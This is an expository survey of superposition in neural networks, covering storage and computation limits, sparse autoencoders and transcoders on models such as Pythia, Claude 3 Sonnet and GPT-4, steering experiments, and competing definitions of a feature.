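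This excludes the useless code but still includes some codes that have enough dimensions for all their features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives a two-dimensional example in which the feature "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (1, 1). The directions overlap, but a linear probe (a set of weights for reading a feature) with the values (1, −1) still reads cat perfectly because it is perpendicular to happy's direction. The probe (0, 1) reads happy perfectly because it is perpendicular to cat's direction. The 2022 definition does not count this as superposition, because WᵀW has an inverse, but Shi and colleagues' definition does. They therefore also count how many features one decoder can recover per dimension. Only a figure above 1 shows that a layer holds more features than it has dimensions.

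The number of features that fit in a given number of dimensions depends on the decoder. Garg and colleagues separate two claims that researchers had often treated as one. Linear representation, which the toy model assumes, means that feature directions add up. Linear accessibility means that a linear probe can read each feature back. With at most k of n features active at once, compressed-sensing search algorithms need on the order of k log(n/k) dimensions. If fixed linear probes must be accurate on every such input, the required number of dimensions grows almost with the square of k.

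Interference adds up across active features. If each of k active features can disturb a reading by a small amount δ, the total error can reach kδ, so δ must shrink in proportion to 1/k. Fitting n directions with overlaps that small takes about (log n)/δ² dimensions, or on the order of k² log n. Garg and colleagues proved that this is close to optimal, since any arrangement needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) · log(n/k) dimensions. They also showed that adding a bias and a nonlinear function to each probe barely helps if the probes must classify on/off features correctly on every input. For a fixed k, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the width of the layer.

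The toy model's ReLU decoder can handle far more active features on typical inputs than it can be guaranteed to handle on every input. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) analysed whether the output of ReLU(WᵀWx + b) shows which features are on, when each feature is either on or off. For n features with well-spread directions in a layer of m dimensions, the decoder almost always succeeds when up to about m/log n features, chosen at random, are active. It is guaranteed to succeed for every possible combination only up to about √m active features.

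One of the paper's examples has 50 features in 25 dimensions, where any two directions have an overlap of 1/7 or −1/7. With k active features, the reading for an inactive feature can rise to k/7, and the reading for an active one can fall to 1 − (k − 1)/7. For k = 3 these limits are 3/7 and 5/7, so a threshold fits between them. For k = 4 both are 4/7 and no threshold works, so correct readings are guaranteed only up to three active features. The paper also shows an input with six active features that the decoder still reads correctly, because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. The experiments of 2022 benefited from this cancellation because they measured average error. Anyone who needs a feature to be readable on every input, including unusual ones, has to use the guaranteed limit, which is three in this example.

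### Computing with shared neurons

Storage leaves open whether a layer can do anything useful with features while they overlap. Elhage and colleagues tested this with the absolute value, which two neurons can compute exactly for one feature:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

An active feature now took a random value between −1 and 1. With three features and six neurons, the network learned exactly this solution. The team then trained networks with 100 features, each 20% less important than the one before, and only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features at two neurons each. As the features became sparser, the neurons became polysemantic and the network computed approximate absolute values for more features than it had neurons. At intermediate levels of sparsity, many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and others with small weights. Such a neuron's strongest activations would appear to come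 from its main feature and its weaker ones from a mix of features, as in the language models of the SoLU study.

Elhage and colleagues traced how some shared neurons worked and found an arrangement they called asymmetric superposition. One neuron reads two features with weights 2 and −1/2, and writes to their outputs with weights 1/2 and 2. If feature 1 has the value 1 and feature 2 is inactive, the neuron's activation is 2. It correctly adds 1 to output 1, but also adds 4 to output 2, which should be 0. If feature 2 has the value −1 and feature 1 is inactive, the activation is 1/2. Output 2 correctly receives 1, and output 1 receives an error of only 1/4. With weights of equal size, the error would be 1 in both cases.

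The arrangement thus protects feature 1 but makes output 2 less accurate. Another neuron limits the damage by strongly inhibiting output 2 when feature 1 is active. The false 4 becomes a negative number, which the output ReLU turns into 0. Errors can still occur when both features are active, because the inhibition can wipe out a correct value for feature 2.

In this experiment only the neurons are shared, because each input and each output still has its own coordinate. A layer inside a deep network would also receive its inputs and pass on its results in superposition. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, designed networks that do this while computing the AND of every pair of n on/off features. An AND is 1 when both features are on, and the obvious circuit uses one neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

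Their design connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and gives it a bias of −1, so that it fires when at least two features in its subset are on. To read the AND of features 3 and 8, one averages the outputs of the neurons connected to both. If just these two features are on, all those neurons output 1. If features 3 and 9 are on instead, only the few that are also connected to feature 9 fire, and the average stays near 0. The method relies on sparsity, because nearly every neuron would fire if many features were active.

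In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved a limit in the other direction, essentially by counting. Suppose a single architecture must be able to output q chosen ANDs in any order, depending on its parameters. There are q! orders, so the parameters must hold at least log₂(q!) bits, which is roughly q log q. A network with a fixed number of layers of m neurons each has on the order of m² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, m² must be at least on the order of q log q, so the network can compute at most about m²/log m features, whereas a layer that only stores features can hold exponentially many.

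All these results concern on/off features of which only a small, fixed number are active. They give growth rates without constant factors. ε is the error allowed in a reading.

| Result | Task | Further assumptions | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hänni and colleagues | All pairwise ANDs of n features | One layer; inputs not in superposition | log⁸ n / ε² is enough |
| Hänni and colleagues | All pairwise ANDs of n features | One layer; inputs in superposition | √n / ε², times powers of log n, is enough |
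| Hänni and colleagues | Many successive layers of n logic gates | At most k gates on in each layer; extra layers that correct errors; failure allowed on a negligible share of inputs | n^(2/3) · k², times powers of log n, is enough |
| Adler and Shavit | Any chosen list of q ANDs | Fixed number of layers and of bits per weight; some errors allowed | At least √(q log q) |
| Adler and Shavit | Any chosen list of q ANDs | At most two inputs on; inputs and outputs in superposition; no errors | √q · log q is enough |

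The figures seem to conflict. The pairwise ANDs of n features make about n²/2 outputs, so √n neurons is roughly the fourth root of the number of outputs, q, far below Adler and Shavit's minimum of about the square root of q. Shi and colleagues resolve this by noting that Hänni and colleagues' network always computes the same complete list of ANDs. Its parameters therefore do not have to specify which ANDs to compute or in what order, and the counting argument does not apply. The limit of m²/log m applies to an architecture that must be able to perform many different tasks, and a particular layer trained for one task may compute more features than that.

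The rates also give little information about networks of realistic size. Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸ n is about 25 billion for a million features. That is less than the 500 billion pairs of features but 25,000 times the number of features, even before dividing by ε².

The exact constants that theorists have worked out depend on what counts as success. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked how wide a stored vector must be if a separate unit reads each pairwise AND from it, so their result applies to the vector's width, not the number of neurons. For random directions and a k that grows much more slowly than n, the vector needs 16k log n dimensions if the average number of wrong outputs must approach zero. It needs half as many, 8k log n, if the probability that all outputs are correct must approach 1. The second requirement is weaker because the units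 share the same readings, so a rare input can cause a great many errors at once and raise the average even though nearly all inputs cause none. Choosing the best bias for the units reduces the two figures to 4k log n and 2k log n.

### Whether training finds such circuits

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't prove that training finds them. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute over a small network trained to compute the ReLU of 100 sparse features with 50 neurons. In 2025, Braun and colleagues reported a lower loss than a network could reach by computing 50 features perfectly and ignoring the rest, and interpreted this as computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the training target also included a linear mixture of the features. When they removed the mixture, the advantage disappeared.

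Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained the network on the clean task. With squared error, it again served half the features and dropped the others, but with the fourth power of the error it served all of them. The fourth power favours many small errors over a few large ones. Four errors of 0.5 have the same total as one error of 1 when squared, but only a quarter of it when raised to the fourth power. According to Shi and colleagues, each feature in the resulting network used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output moved to the second feature in every pair they tested. This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, but only for one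 task, and under a loss that language models are not trained with.

Finding a computed feature inside a network does not prove that the network uses it. Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random, untrained weights makes every pairwise AND readable by a linear probe. A successful probe for "French and angry" could therefore be detecting a by-product of the weights that no later layer uses.

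### Interference in the weights

When the features of two connected layers overlap, the weights between them are affected too. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note whose findings are described as very preliminary, studies this by reinterpreting the storage model as the simplest possible circuit, which should connect each feature only to itself. The entries of WᵀW are then the effective weights from feature to feature. For two features stored as opposites, the rows of this matrix are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The 1s are the intended circuit. The −1s look as if they are there to make each feature suppress the other, although the task doesn't require this. Olah and colleagues call such entries interference weights. They affect what the network computes and may be one cause of adversarial examples, but they don't help it perform its task.

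In a network with 100 features and 20 dimensions, the team measured how much the loss changed when they removed each effective weight, which separated the useful weights from the interference. In a second network trained from a different random start, the useful weights were again clearly positive, but the interference weights were unrelated to those in the first. Similar patterns had appeared in an earlier Anthropic study of a small language model.

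In this simple case the useful weights are also the large ones, so discarding small weights would nearly solve the problem. In the language model, useful and interfering weights overlapped in size for a feature that responds to base64, a way of writing data as text. To reproduce this, the team built a toy network that has to approximate ReLU(Ax + v), where A is a sparse random matrix of intended connections and v is a constant vector. With 128 features in 16 dimensions, the two kinds of weight overlapped in size there as well.

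This makes it hard to read a model's circuits globally, that is, to learn from the weights what the model would do on all inputs. Even someone who knew every feature correctly would find a vast number of connections among them, many of them meaningless. Removing each connection to see whether it matters would take too much computation, because the number of connections grows with the square of the number of features. The team was already working with tens of millions of features, which makes at least a hundred trillion pairs. Anthropic's attribution graphs avoid much of the problem by showing only how features influence one another on one particular input. Olah and colleagues think alignment work can probably ignore interference weights, but say they are not fully convinced.

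Weights cannot always be separated as features are, because the observed weights are not always the sum of the weights of many small circuits. The note gives a counterexample in which a network stores two features as opposites in one dimension and must double each. A single weight of 2 doubles both, but adding the weights of the two circuits would give 4.

### Mixed neurons without a shortage of space

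Polysemantic neurons, which originally motivated the superposition hypothesis, can also arise in layers with enough neurons for every feature. Rotating two perpendicular features by 45 degrees can produce them. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues summarise, described another cause, which they called incidental polysemanticity, in networks with at least as many neurons as features. The random weights at the start of training can push several features towards the same neuron, and noise, or a training penalty that favours sparse activations, can then keep them there. They established this mechanism in simplified settings and observed it in trained models.

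Such accidents need not be rare. Suppose 100 features each start out closest to a random one of 1,000 neurons. There are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so about five pairs will do so on average, even though nine tenths of the neurons are free. The layer has room for every feature without this mixing, so in principle one could undo it without losing any. When features outnumber dimensions, separating them requires a wider layer. A single neuron's responses look the same in both cases, so listing everything it responds to is not enough to determine how many features the layer holds.

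In language models, some apparent mixing of features may be a response to a single word with several meanings. A neuron that fires for both "river bank" and "financial bank" looks polysemantic, but it may be responding to the word "bank" before later layers have worked out its meaning. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tested how much this affects the usual measures of superposition and found that shared word forms accounted for most of what those measures detected, leaving only a small remainder for superposition.

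## Sparse autoencoders: searching real models for features

In a toy network, an experimenter can read each feature's direction from the weights. Nobody has a list of features for a language model, so researchers must infer them from its activations. If the superposition hypothesis is right, each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a much larger set, and searching for such a set should find the directions that the model uses. This method is called sparse dictionary learning, and Arora and colleagues had already applied it to word vectors.

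The alternative was to train models without superposition. Anthropic's researchers spent considerable time on this, and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why they gave up. Forcing a network to use only one neuron at a time does remove superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. The paper illustrates why with a single on/off neuron and four equally common features, exactly one of which is present in any text. Each feature predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model is certain a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training to predict the next token therefore favours the neuron that fires for two features,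 even though superposition is impossible here.

### Three directions in a plane

A small example shows how a preference for sparse sums can recover more directions than there are dimensions. Take three features whose directions lie at 120° to one another, like the triangle in the toy model:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose the activation vector is (1, 0). The simplest explanation is that feature 1 has the value 1 and the others are inactive. But the three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount t to all three coefficients leaves the vector unchanged:

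(1, 0) = (1 + t)d₁ + t d₂ + t d₃ for any t ≥ 0

So there are infinitely many decompositions, even without negative coefficients. The coefficients sum to 1 + 3t, so a penalty on their sum selects t = 0, which uses a single direction. The rule also works for two active features. If features 1 and 2 are 0.8 and 0.6, the vector is (0.5, 0.52), and the decomposition with the smallest sum recovers 0.8 and 0.6.

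When three features are active, the rule gives the wrong values because it subtracts the smallest value from all three. It turns (0.9, 0.5, 0.2) into (0.7, 0.3, 0), and it reduces three equally active features to zero, as in the toy model's triangle. This error matters less when features are sparser. If each feature is independently active on 5% of inputs, all three are active on only one input in 8,000.

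The penalty also helps to find the directions. Suppose someone guessed three directions halfway between the true ones, at 60°, 180° and 300°. Non-negative combinations of these can also reach every point in the plane, but (1, 0) needs two of them with a coefficient of 1 each, for a sum of 2 instead of 1. If most inputs contain at most one active feature, the true directions have the lower average penalty. PCA could not find all three true directions, because it returns at most two directions in a plane.

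### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one hidden layer that learns the directions and the coefficients together. Its hidden units are its latents. Many papers call them features, but whether a latent corresponds to something the language model itself uses is a separate question. For an activation vector h, the SAE computes

z = ReLU(E(h − b) + c)

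ĥ = Dz + b

The encoder, with weights E and biases c, turns h into a list z of latent activations. The decoder turns the list into a reconstruction ĥ. Column i of D, written dᵢ, is the direction of latent i, and b is a constant vector. Training minimises the average of

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum of the latent activations is the L1 penalty, weighted by λ. Halving every zᵢ and doubling every dᵢ would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so the directions need a fixed length. *Llama Scope* (2024), which presents a set of SAEs for Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B, resets the columns of D to length 1 after each training batch.

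Like the toy model's decoder, an SAE's encoder is simpler than the search algorithms of compressed sensing, and it can miss the decomposition with the smallest sum. If the encoder measures how far (0.5, 0.52) points along each of the three directions in the plane, it gets 0.5 and 0.2 for the first two features instead of 0.8 and 0.6. Changing the encoder's weights cannot fully fix this. To read feature 1 correctly when either of the other features may also be present, the encoder would need a direction perpendicular to both d₂ and d₃, and the plane contains no such direction. Bricken and colleagues saw this weakness as an advantage, because a stronger method might recover features that the language model itself cannot read, whereas an SAE has much the same architecture as the model's own MLP layers. An SAE can also handle the billions of activation vectors that they thought necessary.

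The L1 penalty has a side effect even when the SAE finds the right direction. To reconstruct (1, 0) with a coefficient a on d₁, the SAE minimises (1 − a)² + λa, and the best a is 1 − λ/2, slightly too small. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this by removing the penalty. Their top-k SAE keeps the k largest latent activations, sets the rest to zero, and trains on the reconstruction error alone:

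z = TopK(E(h − b))

To check whether the L1 penalty shrinks activations, they froze the decoder and the choice of active latents in trained SAEs, and adjusted only the sizes of the activations to improve the reconstruction. The activations tended to grow in SAEs trained with the penalty, as expected if it had shrunk them, but not in top-k SAEs. Top-k SAEs also reconstructed the model's activations better with the same number of active latents. Their drawback is that they use exactly k latents for every token, however simple or complicated the text.

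To train an SAE, researchers run the language model on a large body of text and save one layer's activation vector for each token. They scale the vectors to a standard size and feed them to the SAE in batches. After each batch, the training algorithm adjusts the SAE's weights and biases to reduce the loss, while the language model stays unchanged. Some latents stop firing during training. A latent that is inactive on every input gets no further updates from the loss, so it stays dead. Bricken and colleagues periodically looked for such latents and reset their encoder weights to match activation vectors that the SAE reconstructed badly. Gao and colleagues initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to model the SAE's remaining reconstruction error.

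### A test with known features

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, first checked the method on artificial data in *Taking Features out of Superposition with Sparse Autoencoders* (2022). They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space and made activation vectors by adding a few of them at a time. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. After training the autoencoder, they found the latent most similar to each true direction and averaged the cosine similarities.

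With a suitable penalty, the SAE recovered nearly all the directions, which slightly surprised the team, who had thought it might find some other set of directions that reconstructed the data equally well. It still worked when the weight of the penalty varied almost tenfold, and when the SAE had up to eight times as many latents as there were features. When the penalty was too weak, however, the SAE reconstructed the vectors well but learned the wrong directions. A low reconstruction error therefore does not prove that an SAE has found the right features. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reports that other researchers reproduced the result.

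The team then needed signs of success that didn't depend on knowing the true features. On the artificial data, surplus latents died once the dictionary was too large, and two dictionaries matched best when the smaller one was the right size. Neither sign appeared clearly when the team trained SAEs on the MLP activations of a six-layer language model. In a typical layer, no latents died even in the largest dictionaries, and dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different directions. Sharkey later suspected that the team hadn't trained these SAEs for long enough. He also regretted publishing a tentative estimate that this small model had more than 100,000 features, because many readers took it too seriously.

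### Small language models

Sharkey later supervised a project that obtained clearer results. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models whose streams have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. A training run took less than an hour on one GPU. In the main comparison, the SAEs had twice as many latents as the stream had dimensions.

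The team used language models to score how interpretable each latent was. They gave GPT-4 five pieces of text that strongly activated the latent, along with its activation on each token, and had GPT-4 write a description of the latent. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's activations on ten other pieces of text, half of them chosen at random. The latent's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. In the early layers, the latents scored far higher than the stream's own axes, random directions, and the directions found by PCA or independent component analysis (which looks for statistically independent directions). The advantage shrank in deeper layers and nearly disappeared in the last one.

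These scores are relative, and many were low. The first five latents in one layer scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. Dictionaries with fewer latents than the stream has dimensions scored about as well as larger ones. The test therefore supports the claim that sparse directions are easier to describe than the alternatives, but it does not show that the model has more features than dimensions.

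A second experiment tested whether the latents affected the model's behaviour. Pythia-410M completed sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the right answer is Bob. Cunningham and colleagues replaced Bob with Vanessa, recorded the latents' activations on the new sentence, and copied some of them into the model while it processed the original sentence. Copying a few latents moved the model's predictions closer to those for the new sentence than copying the same number of PCA components.

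Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had meanwhile studied a smaller model in more depth, a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs of many sizes on 8 billion activation vectors from these neurons and concentrated on one SAE with 4,096 latents. Because the neurons form a privileged basis, the researchers could compare the latents directly with the neurons they were meant to improve on.

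One of the researchers scored samples from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The samples covered the whole range of activations from weak to strong, unlike those in the SoLU study. A score above 8 meant that the unit was quite interpretable, and 0 meant that the scorer could not form a hypothesis. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. In an automated test, Anthropic's model Claude used a description of each unit to predict which tokens the unit made more likely. Its predictions were right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

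The researchers examined one latent for Arabic script in particular detail. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent, and 98% of those that activated it strongly. No single neuron was equivalent to the latent, and the one that correlated best with it responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The researchers also trained a second transformer from a different random start, and its SAE contained a very similar latent (correlation 0.91).

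An SAE might find such latents in any network that processes text, because text itself has structure. To test this, the team randomly shuffled the transformer's weights and trained another SAE on the shuffled model. Many of the new SAE's latents each responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. The first SAE's richer latents therefore depend on what the transformer learned, at least in this small model.

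### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

At the time, it was unclear whether the method would work on large models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the latents were dead, which left roughly 12 million.

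The descriptions were now too abstract to check by looking for particular characters, as the Arabic script test had done, so the team asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well each text that activated a latent matched the latent's description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). For four latents chosen for their simple interpretations, the texts that produced the strongest activations matched the descriptions well, and those that produced weaker ones matched less well. One of these latents fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the team had trained the SAE only on text. It also responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks.

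The team also compared 100 randomly chosen latents with 100 randomly chosen MLP neurons, and the latents scored considerably higher on the automated tests of interpretability. Nor were the latents just copies of neurons in earlier layers. For 82% of the latents sampled from the smallest SAE, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The team could not measure well how often a latent stays inactive when its supposed concept is present, because that requires an unbiased sample of texts about the concept.

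Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained a top-k SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens' worth of activations from GPT-4, five sixths of the way through the model. Only 7% of the latents were dead. They wanted better tests than reconstruction error, since an SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct everything by giving each possible activation vector its own latent, and nobody would learn anything from it. They compared SAEs of different sizes in four ways:

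- They replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model predicted text.
- They checked whether any single latent could separate the two classes in each of 61 datasets, for example texts with positive and negative sentiment.
- They looked for simple patterns of tokens that predicted when a latent fires, and counted both false alarms and misses.
- They removed one latent at a time and measured how widely the effects spread over the model's predictions.

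Larger SAEs generally did better on all of these tests. In GPT-2 small, an older open model, removing a latent had an effect equivalent to changing 10–14% of the predictions, compared with 60% for removing one coordinate of the residual stream. But Gao and colleagues reported that many of the activations they sampled, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning. They pointed out that the automated scores in use at the time could hide this. For example, one latent fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored highly for it, even though that description also covers many texts on which the latent does not fire.

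The replacement test shows how much of a model's processing an SAE misses, but the result depends heavily on how the damage is measured. Cunningham and colleagues reported that replacing the activations of one layer in Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40, roughly as if it had to choose among 40 equally likely tokens instead of 25. Bricken and colleagues compared the damage with that of deleting the MLP layer's activations. By this measure, the SAE with 4,096 latents preserved 79% of the layer's contribution, and one with 131,072 latents preserved 94.5%. The GPT-4 SAE preserved 98.2% on a similar measure, but deleting the residual stream ruins a model, so even a poor reconstruction looks good in comparison. Gao and colleagues therefore compared GPT-4 with models trained on less compute. With the reconstruction in place, it predicted text only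 as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

### Transcoders

An SAE breaks up the activations at one point in a model but leaves open how the next layer uses them. Between the latents before an MLP layer and the latents after it there are still thousands of shared neurons. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE but a different target. It receives the input u of an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output:

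L = ‖MLP(u) − (Dz + b)‖² + sparsity penalty

According to Shi and colleagues, the reconstruction then covers the computation of part of the network as well as its activations. Each latent reads from the residual stream along one direction and writes to it along another. The dot product of one latent's writing direction with a later latent's reading direction gives a connection between them that doesn't pass through any neurons. Many of these connections may be interference weights like those Olah and colleagues studied in their toy model.

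In 2025, Ameisen et al. and Lindsey et al. at Anthropic used transcoders to trace circuits in language models. Their version, the cross-layer transcoder, lets a latent contribute to the outputs of several later MLP layers, so a feature that persists across layers does not need a new latent in each one. They used it to draw attribution graphs, which trace the model's answer to a single prompt back through the active latents. These graphs describe the transcoder's approximation of the model, so each path is a hypothesis that researchers still have to test in the model itself.

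### What steering adds to a label

Researchers usually label a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most. Such a label describes what goes along with the latent but not what the latent does. An SAE never sees the later layers during training, so a latent could reflect a real pattern in the activations that the model makes no use of. Steering tests this by changing the latent's activation while the model runs. To set latent i to a value v, the researcher changes the activation vector to

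h′ = h + (v − zᵢ)dᵢ

and lets the remaining layers continue from there. The part of h that the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in place.

Templeton and colleagues studied a latent that seemed to represent errors in code. It fired on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions. These activations could have come from a latent that only detects errors, so the team tested whether changing the latent's activation would affect the model's output. When they raised it to three times its usual maximum on a correct program, the model invented an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on a faulty program, the model gave the output that the program would have produced without the mistake.

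Another latent fired on functions that perform addition, including functions that only call another function that adds. The team activated it while the model read a program that multiplies 1 by 2. The model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. The latent had been labelled using only examples where it fired without intervention. Here the team tested the label on a program where the latent would otherwise have been inactive, and the model's output matched the label.

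These interventions were very strong. The model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the team set the bridge latent to ten times its normal maximum. Such an experiment shows that a direction can produce an effect, but not that it does so at ordinary strength. Removing a latent where it is naturally active gives better evidence of its ordinary effect. When Bricken and colleagues did this with the Arabic script latent, their model became worse at predicting Arabic text.

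A correct label can also fail to predict the effect of steering. Goel, Kauvar and Turner give an example in the May 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, an informal collection of early results. They asked a model for the colour of grass and found two transcoder latents that both fired on "green", had similar activating texts and made similar tokens more likely. Suppressing one changed the answer to red, while suppressing the other changed nothing. The second latent fed later latents concerned with hex codes, the six-character codes that programmers use for colours. When the researchers asked for the hex code for green, suppressing the second latent changed the answer to the code for blue.

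They then collected ten groups of three to five latents that looked alike, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents in each group by how likely they were to have this effect. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given only the texts that activate each latent. It scored 0.355 when also given information about the later latents each one influences and the tokens it makes more likely. The groups were chosen to be hard, so these scores are weak evidence about typical latents, but activating texts alone were a poor guide to causal effects in this test.

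### How researchers use these tools in 2026

Anthropic now uses SAEs to investigate specific behaviours. Der, Kamath and Thompson describe the usual procedure in the June 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. Researchers start from transcripts in which a model does something worrying and look for latents that are active there, such as ones for distress or for the model's awareness of being tested. They can then check other transcripts for the same latents, or build attribution graphs to study the behaviour further. This kind of work has become part of safety audits.

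The volume of SAE output is a practical obstacle. An SAE produces a separate list of active latents for each token, so even a short transcript can yield thousands of activations, many of them about grammar or word choice. Der and colleagues tried averaging the residual stream over each turn of a conversation and training an SAE on the averages, using Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. In one conversation, the assistant wrongly named 95 as the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9. The most active latents of an ordinary SAE related to digits and arithmetic, while the most active latent of the SAE trained on averages related to wrong answers to number puzzles.

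A language model acting as judge preferred the averaged SAE's latents as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to pick the right turn from ten candidates, it succeeded 74% of the time with those latents and 95% of the time with ordinary latents, which often respond to particular words in the text.

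## What counts as a feature

Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so judging whether an SAE latent matches a real feature requires a definition of "feature" that doesn't depend on such a list. Elhage and colleagues discussed three definitions in 2022, and later work has relied on two more, often without stating them.

### Five definitions and their hard cases

The glossary of *Zoom In* gives the broadest definition, which counts any function of the input as a feature. Even "cat or car" is then a single feature, so no neuron is polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues found this unsatisfactory because the properties that interested them seemed special. Curve detectors, for instance, form in many different vision models, which one would not expect of an arbitrary mixture.

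Requiring instead that people understand the property would still admit "cat or car", and it would exclude properties that nobody understands yet. Elhage and colleagues gave the example of AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, which might rely on some chemical structure that no chemist has described. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case, in which a small transformer learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using Fourier transforms. Researchers understood its strategy only afterwards, but it would be odd to conclude that the network had no features until then.

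The working definition of a feature in 2022 was a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with its own neuron. An unknown chemical structure can meet this definition, but "cat or car" presumably doesn't, since a network with spare neurons wouldn't need to combine the two. Elhage and colleagues called the definition slightly circular. It also doesn't specify how large the network must be. Lewis Smith (2024), in *The 'Strong' Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, asked whether "dog" and "greyhound" are both simple concepts, or whether one is a variation of the other. One network might have a neuron for dogs and a larger one a neuron for each breed, and the definition doesn't specify which network to use.

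A more practical definition is a direction that the model uses, because researchers can test this on the model they have. But a model may write a feature along one direction and read it along another. Suppose a layer represents "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (10, 1), which are almost parallel (cosine similarity 0.995). A probe with the values (1, −10) still reads cat perfectly, because it gives 1 for cat and 10 − 10 = 0 for happy, yet it is almost perpendicular to the direction that represents cat. Garg and colleagues point out that such cases are possible unless the vectors' lengths are limited. Whether a model uses a feature is also a matter of degree. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claims about a feature, from its mere presence in the activations, for which a successful probe is evidence, to an explanation of the network's computation, which requires interventions.

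A fifth definition, based on SAEs, is that a feature is an element of the sparsest description of the activations. Smith's test case is a model that represents coloured shapes with three directions for colours and three for shapes. If these are perpendicular and have length 1, a red circle is the sum of two of them, which gives an L1 penalty of 2. A dictionary with a separate direction for each of the nine combinations needs only one coefficient, which gives a penalty of √2 (about 1.41). The sparsest description therefore has nine elements, although the model uses only six directions.

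A combination such as "red circle" can sometimes be a feature in its own right. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) points out that a plain sum of features leaves out how they relate to one another. A picture of a red circle and a blue square gives red + circle + blue + square, and so does a picture of a blue circle and a red square. A model that can tell these pictures apart needs more than separate directions for colors and shapes, perhaps a direction for red circles. Whether "red circle" is a feature therefore depends on what the model does with it, and cannot be determined from sparsity alone.

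Elhage and colleagues deliberately did not commit to a definition. They cited the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who described how mathematicians revise their definitions when they meet counterexamples. Researchers have since revised the linear representation hypothesis several times in this way.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The hypothesis concerns how a network represents its features, whatever they are. Writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of July 2024, Olah noted that the 2022 statement of it, as a weighted sum of feature directions, ran together two ideas, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He regarded linear behaviour as the deeper idea and stated it as two claims:

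- **Composition as addition.** When several features are present, the network adds their vectors.
- **Intensity as scaling.** When a feature is stronger, or the network is more confident of it, the vector becomes longer but keeps its direction. An ambiguous reference to Monday produces a shorter "Monday" vector than a clear one.

Both claims are about how features map to activations. The features themselves can be complicated nonlinear functions of the input. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* describes an encoding that the scaling claim rules out, in which a small activation along a direction means a cat and a larger one means a dog. In theory, a network could store any number of features in one direction this way.

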